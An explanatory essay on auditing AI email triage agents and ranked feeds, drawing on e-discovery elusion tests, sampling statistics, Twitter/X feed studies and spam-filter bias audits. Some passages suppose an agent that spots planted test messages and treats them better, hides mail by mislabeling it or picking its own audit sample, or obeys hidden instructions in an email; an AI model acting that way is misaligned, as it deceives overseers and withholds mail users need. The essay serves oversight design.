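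Users may not be able to tell what enforces a filter's promises. alfred_'s documentation says that the agent never permanently deletes anything, but it doesn't explain what prevents this. It also doesn't specify whether code or a model applies the persistent rules. A user can test "always surface" by sending a dull, newsletter-like message from an address on the list. If the agent archives the message, the guarantee has failed, but passing the test once doesn't prove that the guarantee will hold next time.

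A guarantee also has to cover every step between the server and the screen. Gmail's filter actions include "Never send it to Spam" and a choice of category, according to Bard College's *Filtering messages in Gmail*. A patient could use them to keep the clinic's notice out of spam and put it in the Primary tab, where AI Inbox can read it. But AI Inbox could still leave out the notice or the new day it gives. To guarantee that the patient sees both, the email program would have to display messages from listed senders itself, with their original subject lines, outside the agent's summary. It should also verify the sender's address, or a scammer could use the clinic's name to get the same treatment.

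The designer must also decide what happens when the software breaks. Sieve keeps the message. Zhang and colleagues chose to block instead. Their system switches to a simpler local model when the cloud model times out, and during the seven-day study this backup blocked every post it handled, which was only 0.32% of the total. This makes sense for someone trying to avoid distressing pictures. An email agent should follow Sieve, because missing a notice is worse for a patient than receiving an extra newsletter.

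### Senders and topics nobody thought of

The stranger offering paid work won't be on anyone's list of guaranteed senders. A rule that showed every first-time sender would let the offer through, but also every cold sales pitch. If the user narrowed the rule to first-time senders who mention "work", it would miss one who wrote "project" or "commission" instead.

Rules can also stop matching the messages they were written for. If the clinic changes booking companies, its notices will come from a new address and the guarantee will no longer apply to them. Software could warn the user when a rule hasn't matched anything for a year, but by then the appointment would have passed.

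People tend to write rules about what they see. The seven people who tried the first version of PILOT almost always created exclusions right after seeing an unwanted post. A shop's newsletter in an inbox prompts the same reaction, but a hidden email from the tenants' association doesn't prompt anyone to write a rule to let it through. Unless users have another way to learn what the agent discards, those who write rules will probably keep adding exclusions and rarely add guarantees.

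In news and search, even a rule like "Always show articles about my medicine's side effects" has no effect on articles that the search service didn't return.

Fixed rules also limit deliberate filtering, but only for the senders and topics they name. If the clinic is on the list and code enforces the list, neither the operator nor a planted instruction can make the agent hide the clinic's mail. An operator could still hide a competitor's offers without breaking any of the user's rules, because few users would think to write one about that competitor.

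## How many discarded items must be checked to catch bad filtering?

If software shows the user a random sample of the agent's discards, a competitor's offer is as likely to turn up as the clinic's notice, and nobody has to think of the right sender in advance. But rare mistakes take many checks to find. Lawyers have checked random samples of rejected documents for years, and their experience shows that small samples can miss mistakes.

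### How lawyers test the documents they reject

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which may hold millions. The side holding the documents usually uses keywords or a classifier to choose which ones people read. Searchers are poor judges of how many relevant documents they have found. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O’Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 study in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%.

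An elusion test gives a better estimate:

1. The side producing the documents gathers everything its search rejected, known as the null set.
2. Software draws a random sample from the null set.
3. Lawyers read the sample and count the relevant documents.
4. They divide that count by the sample size to get the elusion rate, then multiply the rate by the size of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents they missed.

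The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved such a test in a dispute over the price of Acthar, a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. Under its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the company would draw a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. It would hand over any relevant documents it found, and the two sides would then discuss whether to change the search terms. The company objected to the cost but gave the judge no evidence of it.

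A later patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502. Favro, the court-appointed special master, estimated in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that it held about 530 relevant documents. He thought reading the whole null set to find them would seem disproportionate. But one targeted search had found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Another search matched 18 more, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them.

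Favro thought the 28 documents cast doubt on the test, partly because Deal Genius had padded the null set with emails from outside the relevant period. But even a perfectly drawn sample of the same size, 0.4% of the null set, would have had about an 89% chance of including none of the 28. The estimate of 530 missed documents was also very rough. Because it was based on only two hits, its 95% confidence range runs from about 70 to 2,000.

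### The odds in one mailbox

The example mailbox has 3,000 discards a month, of which nine are wrong. If the user checks five at random each day, or 150 a month, each wrong message has a 5% chance of being checked. The chance of missing all nine is about 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%, so the user has a 37% chance of finding at least one.

In symbols, if the user checks n of N discards and k of them are wrong:

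```
chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k
```

To be 95% sure of finding one, the user needs the chance that all of them escape to be 5%. Solving for n gives:

```
n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))
```

For nine wrong messages, this comes to about 850 checks, or 28 a day, which is more than the 20 messages a day the agent shows.

Now suppose the 150 checks find nothing. To see how bad the filter could still be, take the highest error rate, p, that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time:

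```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × p ≈ 3        (taking logarithms, for small p)
p ≈ 3/n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 150 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as 3/150, or 2%. That would be 60 wrongly discarded messages a month, nearly seven times the actual number.

| Wrong messages among 3,000 discards | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
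|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | About 145 |
| 9 | 37% | About 850 |
| 2 | 10% | About 2,330 |
| 1 | 5% | 2,850 |

In the worrying case, shown in the third row, the agent hides two letters from a lawyer and makes no other mistakes. The user has a 10% chance of finding at least one of them, and would have to read most of the discarded mail to raise that chance to 95%.

Checking for longer helps if the mistakes continue. If the filter wrongly discards nine messages every month, a user who checks five discarded messages at random each day has a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake within six months. Random checks are useful for measuring a filter, but they recover very little mail. The user would find only about one in 20 of the wrongly discarded messages, so most people in the patient's position would still miss the appointment.

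Legal teams often use samples of about 2,400 documents regardless of the case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this "odd fixation" to the size needed for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is too wide to be much use when the error rate is 0.3%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) also criticises lawyers for specifying samples by margin of error, because this makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

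### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

The elusion rate is the share of discarded messages that the user wanted, but users care more about the share of their wanted mail that was discarded. Suppose a user wanted 300 of the 600 messages that the agent showed, and the agent discarded nine others the user wanted. The user lost about 3% of the wanted mail. If the user wanted only 21 of the 600, the same nine are 30% of the wanted mail, though the elusion rate is still 0.3%.

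Lawyers therefore also estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, elusion tests became popular partly because a useful direct estimate of recall requires a very large sample when relevant documents are rare. Many teams calculate recall from the elusion test instead, but this assumes the human reviewers made no mistakes with the documents they read.

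Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs on document review, gives a hypothetical example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never open another 4 million. An elusion test suggests that the unopened pile contains 80,000 relevant documents, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. True recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

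The gap can be large in practice too. O'Halloran and colleagues had ten barristers review documents from an Irish lawsuit and found that the elusion test produced "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates". In the worst comparison that Forrest quotes from their study, the test put recall at 91%, while a sample that included the reviewers' decisions put it at 55%. The maker of the review tool recommended the elusion test, and two of the five researchers had created a rival tool. However, an independent reviewer judged the samples without knowing the earlier decisions.

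A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found that checking only the discard pile can overstate recall, the share of relevant documents found. A 24-person team working with a classifier reviewed about 45,000 documents from an opioid archive, sampled its discard pile and reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, which put the team's recall at 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that documents wrongly rejected by reviewers were left out of the production but never entered the discard pile, so the team's test could not catch them.

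Some courts now require broader samples. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, a judge rejected one company's plan to leave out documents that had been through quality control and ordered it to sample everything the classifier had covered, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). In another case, the parties told the court in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that they still disagreed about how to validate their review.

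An inbox has a similar gap, because a sample of the agent's discards can't contain what the spam filter or the tab sorter removed first. The sample should therefore come from all the mail the server accepted. It should also include some messages the agent showed, so that the user can compare each original with its summary and catch anything the summary left out.

### Checking some messages more often

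The user can get more from 150 checks by concentrating them where a mistake would matter most. Suppose 200 of the month's discards come from known contacts or mention health or legal matters, and the user checks 100 of those and 50 of the other 2,800. If the agent has hidden two letters from the user's lawyer, the chance of finding at least one rises from 10% to 75%. But if the two hidden messages are among the other 2,800, the chance drops from 10% to 3.5%.

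Statisticians call this stratified sampling. To estimate the total number of mistakes, the software has to weight each group by its size:

```
estimated mistakes = sum of (group size × mistakes found ÷ messages checked)
```

Each mistake found in the 100 priority checks counts as two in the estimate, while each one found in the other 50 checks counts as 56, so a single unlucky draw can change the estimate a lot. Ordinary software should also assign items to the two groups, using the address book and a list of words, because an agent could hide a lawyer's letter by labeling it as an advertisement.

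Removing obvious junk from the sample also helps. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a dispute in which Epic complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatic email. Epic argued that counting these emails could let Apple report recall above 75% while finding only 57% of everything else. The final order excluded any document that made up more than 2% of the collection.

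If half of the example mailbox's discards were offers from shops the user had chosen to hide, all 150 checks could go to the other 1,500 messages. The chance of finding at least one of the nine mistakes would rise from 37% to 61%. But the software should exclude only senders the user has named from the checks, because a rule that excluded all repetitive mail could also exclude the clinic's notices.

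### Pooling checks across users

If 1,000 users with similar mailboxes each check five discards a day, they make 5,000 checks a day. If 0.3% of discards are mistakes, they find about 15 mistakes a day, or 450 a month.

The pool is large enough to reveal a general bias. Suppose a tenth of all discards come from small associations, and the agent makes mistakes with their mail twice as often as usual. The pool would include about 15,000 of their messages each month, and users would find about 90 mistakes among them, compared with 45 at the usual rate. Without the bias, chance would rarely push the count above 60, provided the software counts a mass mailing to many users only once. A single user would check 15 messages from associations in a month and would need most of a year to find one mistake.

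Pooling users' reports could also expose an operator that discarded a competitor's offers across thousands of mailboxes, although the number of wrong discards wouldn't show whether it did so on purpose. Each user's software could limit its reports to the type of sender and whether the discard was wrong. Someone other than the operator should collect those reports.

Pooling checks doesn't improve the chance of catching an attack on one person. If someone hides two messages in a single mailbox, the chance of finding them is still 10%, because only that user's 150 checks can do so and the other 149,850 are of other people's mail. Even if one of the two turned up, it would be one more mistake among about 450 in the pooled results. The user is better placed than someone reviewing those results to notice that the message came from a lawyer and search for others from the same address.

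Following up on a single hit can be very effective. In the Deal Genius case, the sample found two relevant documents, but follow-up searches found many more. When a user marks a discarded email as wrongly filtered, an email program could similarly offer to list every discard from that sender.

### Planting messages

A tester can also send the agent messages whose importance is already known. For example, software could send 20 realistic appointment changes over several weeks and record how many the agent shows. If the agent discards such messages 10% of the time, the chance that it discards at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Random sampling would need far more checks to find the same weakness because real appointment changes are rare.

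The result applies only to messages like the planted ones. An agent that discards 10% of appointment changes might handle job offers perfectly, or never show them. Planted messages also come from senders with no history, unless real contacts help. The tenant could ask the association to send a harmless test email from its usual address. This would reveal a block on that sender, but not a filter that hides only emails mentioning the rent dispute.

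An agent could also recognise a planted message and treat it better than real mail, a problem that affects whole test accounts too. Tests therefore need to resemble ordinary messages in wording and timing. But a realistic test message about a changed appointment could send a patient to the clinic on the wrong day, so the email program has to remove or clearly label it after the agent has decided what to do with it and before the user reads it. The program should also keep the test out of the agent's training data, or the agent may learn to treat the test's sender as important.

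### Drawing the sample outside the agent

An agent that chose its own sample could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. If it merely knew in advance which messages the user would check, it could treat those correctly and mishandle the rest. A sound procedure would have the following order:

1. The mail server records every message on arrival.
2. The agent makes its decisions, and the email program saves them.
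3. Separate software picks messages at random from the saved list.
4. The email program shows the user the originals, without going through the agent.

The software has to keep a copy of each message until the draw, in case the agent deletes the original. It also has to stop the agent from changing a decision once the draw has started. AI Inbox users could do a rough version of this by hand in the ordinary inbox, but they would have to work out which messages the digest had left out.

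Nobody should be able to keep drawing samples until one looks good. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers stop reviewing if a sample contains no relevant documents. If it contains some, they use it to train the classifier and later draw another sample. The process is therefore more likely to stop when a sample, by chance, makes the review look better than it is. With nine mistakes in the example mailbox, 150 checks find none of them 63% of the time. An operator allowed three separate draws could report a sample with no mistakes 95% of the time without improving the filter. The operator should therefore publish the result of every draw.

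For news and search, the draw has the same limit as a log and can include only items that the agent received.

### Who decides whether a discard was wrong?

Users are the obvious judges of their own mail, and checking five messages a day might take a minute. But users who know the messages were rejected may expect them to be unimportant, which Forrest lists as one source of bias in legal review. Mixing in some messages that the agent showed, without saying which are which, would reduce this bias.

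Careful experts also miss relevant documents. In the Redgrave study, the expert marked 73 of the 1,000 documents as relevant without seeing the decisions of a generative AI tool. He then looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected but the tool had flagged, and this time he could see the tool's reasoning. He changed his mind about ten, according to *Results Are In*, an article by Keeling, one of the study's authors, on the website of the company that sells the tool. If all ten changes were right, the expert had at first missed 12% of the relevant documents. Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people with AI. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him.

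For an inbox, this suggests that the user should judge each message before seeing the agent's reason for discarding it. Occasional mistakes by the user matter less than the small sample. If the user recognised 88% of the wrong discards they checked, the chance of finding at least one in a month would fall from 37% to 33%.

An employer could spare users the work by having its staff judge the sample. But staff would have to read private mail, and they might not recognize a dull note from a stranger as the job offer an employee had been waiting for.

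A second model could read all 3,000 discards instead of a sample. In the Redgrave study, the generative tool found 88% of the relevant documents, but 71% of those it flagged were irrelevant. At the same rates, a second model would find about eight of the nine wrong discards and also flag about 20 messages that were rightly discarded. Reading those 28 messages a month is much easier than making 850 checks. This estimate is optimistic, though, because relevant documents were far more common in that collection than wrong discards are in the mailbox, and false alarms usually make up a larger share of what is flagged when the target is rarer.

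The second model should come from a different company, since two copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Even then, an email with hidden instructions might fool both. The user would still need to check a few random messages that both models had rejected, and the rule of three would apply to those checks too.

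## Does a chronological or unfiltered view reveal what the ranking did?

Random checks can estimate how much wanted mail an agent discards, but it takes many checks to show that the agent discards a larger share from one kind of sender than from another. It can be quicker to compare what a person sees under ranking with a baseline, which is what the same person would see without ranking, and measure the difference for each source or topic.

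On social media, the usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Several platforms offer one, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

### The amplification ratio

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared a group of users who had a ranked feed with a group who had a chronological one. For any set of posts, they worked out what share of each group saw at least one:

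```
amplification = (share of ranked group ÷ share of chronological group) − 1
```

Suppose 4,000 people have the ranked feed and 1,000 have the chronological one. A newspaper's posts reach 600 people in the ranked group (15%) and 100 in the chronological group (10%). The amplification is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 − 1, or 50%. If the posts had reached only 200 people in the ranked group (5%), the amplification would be −50%.

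Measured amplification can change when researchers count several sources together. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach the same 10 people out of 100 in the chronological group, and each reaches 20 out of 100 in the ranked group, so each politician's amplification is 100%. If the ranked feed shows both of them to the same 20 people, the party's amplification is also 100%. If it shows them to two groups of 20 with no overlap, the party reaches 40 people instead of 10, and its amplification is 300%.

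### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, who included Twitter employees, compared this group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

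Researchers tracked tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Every party had a larger reach in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, in some cases three times as large. In six countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ranked feed amplified Canada's Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the UK, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

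But when the researchers measured each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification. They explain that politicians' audiences can overlap, as in the example above. The results therefore show that ranking favoured right-wing parties' combined reach, but not that it favoured the typical right-wing politician.

The ranking could still affect the control group indirectly, because its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share. Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured differences smaller than the true effects.

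### Two feeds for the same person

Researchers can also collect both the ranked and chronological feeds from each participant, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues did with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension saved the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

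The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Comparing the ranking with a chronological feed reveals what the ranking changed, but people's own ratings are needed to tell whether they wanted the change.

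For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred US users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
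| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The last two rows classify posts by content, so they overlap with the others. A user who saw only the ranked feed could hardly have guessed that news organisations had lost more than half their share.

### What people saw and what they believed

A large change in what people see may not change their opinions. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and colleagues tested this with Meta during the 2020 US election. They studied 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December and gave some of them chronological feeds, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

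*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds but cut uncivil content by almost half. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political knowledge and polarisation didn't change significantly.

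The finding about untrustworthy sources may not describe Facebook's usual ranking. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the changes could explain a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds, although they defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess's team.

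A company could also improve its ranking temporarily because it knew researchers were watching, so anyone comparing an email agent's summaries with the inbox should repeat the comparison later.

Gauthier and colleagues did find effects on opinions. They randomly assigned X users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, a switch to the ranked one made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party didn't change measurably. (Hostility can respond to other changes in ranking, as a browser-extension experiment found in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective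 polarization* (2024).)

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their opinions. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

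The Facebook result therefore doesn't rule out that ranking influenced opinions, since turning it off may not undo its earlier effects. The chronological feed used as a baseline also isn't independent of the ranking. On X, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one.

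The same thing could happen with email. If an agent hides newsletters from the tenants' association, the tenant won't open them, and the association may eventually remove the tenant's address from its mailing list as inactive. Later newsletters would then be missing from both the inbox and the summary, so comparing the two would show no difference.

### Why time order isn't neutral

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows a newspaper that posts 48 times a day and 12 friends who each post once. If the posts are spread evenly over the day, the newest 20 posts will include about 16 from the newspaper and four from friends. A ranked feed with ten of each would cut the newspaper's share from 80% to 50%. A researcher could report this as suppression of news, but the user might see it as a fairer balance.

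This may explain part of the fall in news on X, because news organisations tend to post often. The fall could still matter to a reader who followed five newspapers to stay informed, because they would see much less of them.

Time order also favours recent posts. A clinic's 8 a.m. closure notice may be hundreds of posts down by the evening, while a joke from five minutes ago is at the top. Ranking could correct this by moving the notice up, but the correction would look like amplification in a comparison with the chronological feed.

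Milli and colleagues also cite internal Twitter tests in which the ranked feed made people spend longer on the platform. Someone who scrolls further sees more posts of every kind, which could partly explain why every party in Huszár's study had positive amplification. The gap between two parties is therefore more informative than either party's figure alone.

Moderation may already have filtered both the chronological and ranked feeds. If a platform removes a post or hides its author's account from everyone, the post is missing from both feeds and its amplification can't be calculated. A chronological feed also normally excludes accounts the user doesn't follow, so it can't show which posts from those accounts the ranking system evaluated but didn't show.

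### Subtracting the summary from the inbox

Email offers a better baseline than a social feed because the user can get an exact list of omissions by removing the messages the summary links to from the ordinary inbox. The order of the inbox doesn't affect this list, so frequent or recent senders gain no advantage. The user doesn't need a control group because the same mailbox provides both the filtered and unfiltered views.

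A plain list of 3,000 omissions a month is too long to read, but software can group them by sender. In this invented example, the tenants' association and the landlord's management company write equally often.

| Sender | In the inbox | In the summaries | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' association | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Management company | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 3,582 | 592 | 2,990 |
| Total | 3,600 | 600 | 3,000 |

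The association's nine omissions are weak evidence by themselves. The agent shows only one message in six, so if it chose at random, it would omit all nine about 19% of the time. The contrast with the management company is much stronger evidence. If the agent picked eight of these 18 emails without regard to the sender, the chance that all eight would come from the company is about 1 in 4,900.

That calculation treats each email as a separate decision, but if the association's nine emails were nearly identical, the agent may have made one misjudgement and repeated it nine times. Software that compared hundreds of pairs of senders would also find a few large gaps by chance. A user could check a suspicious gap against the next month's mail, which wasn't used to find it.

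Subtracting one list from another can also show which step lost a message. AI Inbox draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, so the user's software could compare all the mail in the account with that tab, and then the tab with the digest. If the clinic's notice is in the account but not in Primary, the tab sorter put it elsewhere, and feedback to AI Inbox won't fix that. If the notice is in Primary but not in the digest, AI Inbox left it out.

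The list is exact only if the email program recorded every message on arrival and every part of the summary links to the emails behind it. If a sentence has no link, the software can't trace it to the emails it came from.

The list of omissions also doesn't show what harm they caused. To find out whether people miss more appointments when they use a triage agent, an operator could leave a random group of users without one, as Twitter did with its ranking. This would be useful evidence about the agent's overall effect, but the operator would have to be willing to run the experiment and publish the result.

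### Mail and web pages that are missing from both views

If the mail server refuses the clinic's notice, or an administrator's quarantine holds it, comparing the inbox with the summary won't show that it's missing. Adding the spam folder and any quarantine the user can open would make the baseline more complete, but would still leave out refused mail.

Web search has no complete list of results to compare with the agent's answer, so the closest substitute is a differently ranked view, such as another company's search results for the same query. If a critical article about a medicine ranks third there but is missing from the agent's answer, the user has reason to investigate the omission.

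The results may differ only because the second engine has a more recent copy of the web or ranks old articles higher. Agreement between the engines doesn't prove the results are complete, because both might have missed the article.

### Why a difference doesn't show intent

Comparing two views shows how much they differ, but several causes can produce the same difference. Huszár and colleagues suggest that the gap between parties may arise because parties use Twitter differently, and they leave the exact cause to future research. Ranking that favours posts with many replies could help one party more than another even if nobody at the company intended it.

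A single comparison of X's feeds could be misleading. Huszár and colleagues found higher amplification for the right in 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, but someone who saw only the 2023 results might attribute the extra conservative content to him. The studies measured different things, so they can't show whether the tilt grew after the purchase, and its cause could have changed even if its direction didn't.

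The nine emails from the tenants' association could likewise be missing because of the tenant's own reading habits, the newsletter format, hidden instructions in an email from the landlord, or an arrangement between the operator and the management company.

Saved comparisons can help narrow down the cause by showing when the difference began. If the agent showed the association's emails until 12 October and omitted every one after that, the user can look for what changed that day. A model update would suggest that the operator caused the difference, though not necessarily on purpose, while a new "hide newsletters" instruction would suggest that the user did. If neither the model nor the instructions changed but an odd email from the landlord arrived that morning, the user should read the original email, including any hidden text.

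## What can outside auditors learn from test accounts and donated data?

A tenant who finds all nine of the tenants' association's emails missing from the agent's summaries knows about only one mailbox. Someone would have to examine many mailboxes to learn whether the agent treats all tenants' associations this way, and the operator may not want to help. Outside auditors can create their own mailboxes, known as test accounts or sock puppets. They can also ask real users for records of what arrived and what the agent showed, a method called data donation.

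### Accounts that differ in one detail

Suppose an auditor suspects that a triage agent treats mail from tenants' associations worse than mail from landlords. The audit could run like this:

1. Create 40 mailboxes and fill each with the same invented history.
2. Run the agent for a week and check that it treats all 40 alike.
3. Send every mailbox the same notice about a meeting. In 20 of them the sender is a tenants' association, and in the other 20 it is a management company. Neither has written before.
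4. Record where the agent puts each notice.

If the agent shows the company's notice in 15 mailboxes and the association's in six, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about 1% of the time. Only the sender's identity differs, so it is the likely cause.

The second step matters because a language model can treat identical mailboxes differently. Kaplan and colleagues made the same check on their cloned TikTok accounts.

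The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, used a single Gmail account for four months to receive emails from candidates, advocacy groups and think tanks. Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the Primary tab but sent more than 90% of Bernie Sanders's and Amy Klobuchar's to Promotions. All three were seeking the Democratic nomination, so party can't explain the difference. Because the test used only one account, nobody could tell how much of the pattern was specific to that mailbox.

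Using more test accounts solves that problem, but a test account has no history of correspondence with a doctor, landlord or friends. An agent that ranks mail by relationships therefore has little information to use, and may treat the account differently from a real person's.

### Records from real mailboxes

Data donation starts with people who already use the filter:

1. The auditor recruits participants and explains what the study will collect.
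2. Each participant downloads an export of their data or installs a browser extension that saves what the service displays.
3. Software on the participant's device removes names or reduces the records to counts.
4. The participant checks the result and sends it.
5. The auditor compares what came in with what the filter showed, across all the participants.

Milli and colleagues studied real users' Twitter feeds, so they could also ask participants which tweets they wanted to see. Auditors can't do this with test accounts, which have no real users behind them.

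An audit of an email triage agent probably needs both data exports and a browser extension. An export can contain every message and its folder, but it may not record what a summary left out. The extension can save the summary, though it misses anything the user reads on a phone.

| | Test accounts | Donated data |
|---|---|---|
| Control | High. The auditor chooses what differs. | Low. Donors differ in many ways at once. |
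| Realism | Low, especially for an agent that learns from relationships | High |
| Sample bias | The invented histories may resemble nobody's mail | Volunteers may be unusually suspicious or technical |
| Privacy | Little risk, because the people are invented | Serious risk to donors and to everyone who wrote to them |
| Legal risk | Fake accounts may break the service's terms | Extensions may break the terms, and data protection law applies |

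A donated sample can be biased toward the auditor's hypothesis. If 500 members of tenants' associations volunteer because they have missed emails, their mailboxes will make the agent look worse than it is for most members.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for email than it was for tweets, because a mailbox contains messages from people who never agreed to take part. To protect them, a donor could send only a table with entries such as "tenants' association: nine received, none shown". The auditor would then have to trust the donor's software to classify the senders correctly.

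Companies have also stopped audits. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated decisions, ran a project in which about 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. It shut the project down in 2021 after Facebook, which owns Instagram, objected that collecting the data broke its terms of service.

### Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo in the 2020 campaign

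The best-known test-account audit of email is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which studied American campaign messages. The researchers set up 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails from July to November 2020.

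Researchers left the mail untouched in 22 test accounts each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked more of the Democratic emails as spam, 95.8% compared with 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

On each service, four of the remaining 12 accounts read every email, four moved everything in the inbox to spam, and four moved everything in spam to the inbox. Gmail reacted most strongly.

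| What the Gmail accounts did | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Read everything | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| Moved spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% | 5.3 |

The gap is half as large in the third row, but only because Gmail filtered out much more of the Democrats' mail and somewhat more of the Republicans'. A smaller disparity doesn't mean more people receive the mail they want.

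Moving mail out of spam had little effect on the other two services. Outlook reduced the share of emails it put in spam by only 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans, which slightly widened the gap between the parties. Reading mail made little difference on any of the three services.

Commentators have misreported these results. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson’s Ridiculous Crusade* claims that the difference "disappeared entirely" once people used their spam filters. It nearly disappeared on Gmail, but only in accounts that repeatedly moved every campaign email out of the spam folder. Few people do that, and those who only read their mail would have seen about the same gap as before.

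The researchers also gave the accounts different ages, genders and names associated with different ethnic groups, none of which affected the filtering. That comparison was well controlled, because accounts with different invented owners subscribed to the same campaigns. The comparison between parties was weaker, because the researchers couldn't control what each party sent or how.

### Similar emails from different senders

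Republican emails might have looked more like spam. To test this, Iqbal and colleagues paired similar emails from the two parties using propensity score matching, which works as follows:

1. Choose features that a spam filter might use.
2. From those features, estimate the probability that an email came from the party whose mail fared worse.
3. Pair each such email with one from the other party that has almost the same probability, and drop any email without a close match.
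4. Compare how often the filter marked each side of the pairs as spam.

They matched emails on ten measurable features, including length, reading difficulty, capital letters, links and images, and separately on the vocabulary of six topic groups. The gaps stayed close to their original size. On Gmail, matching on either of two topic groups reduced the gap by about 16 or 17 points, but it remained above 40.

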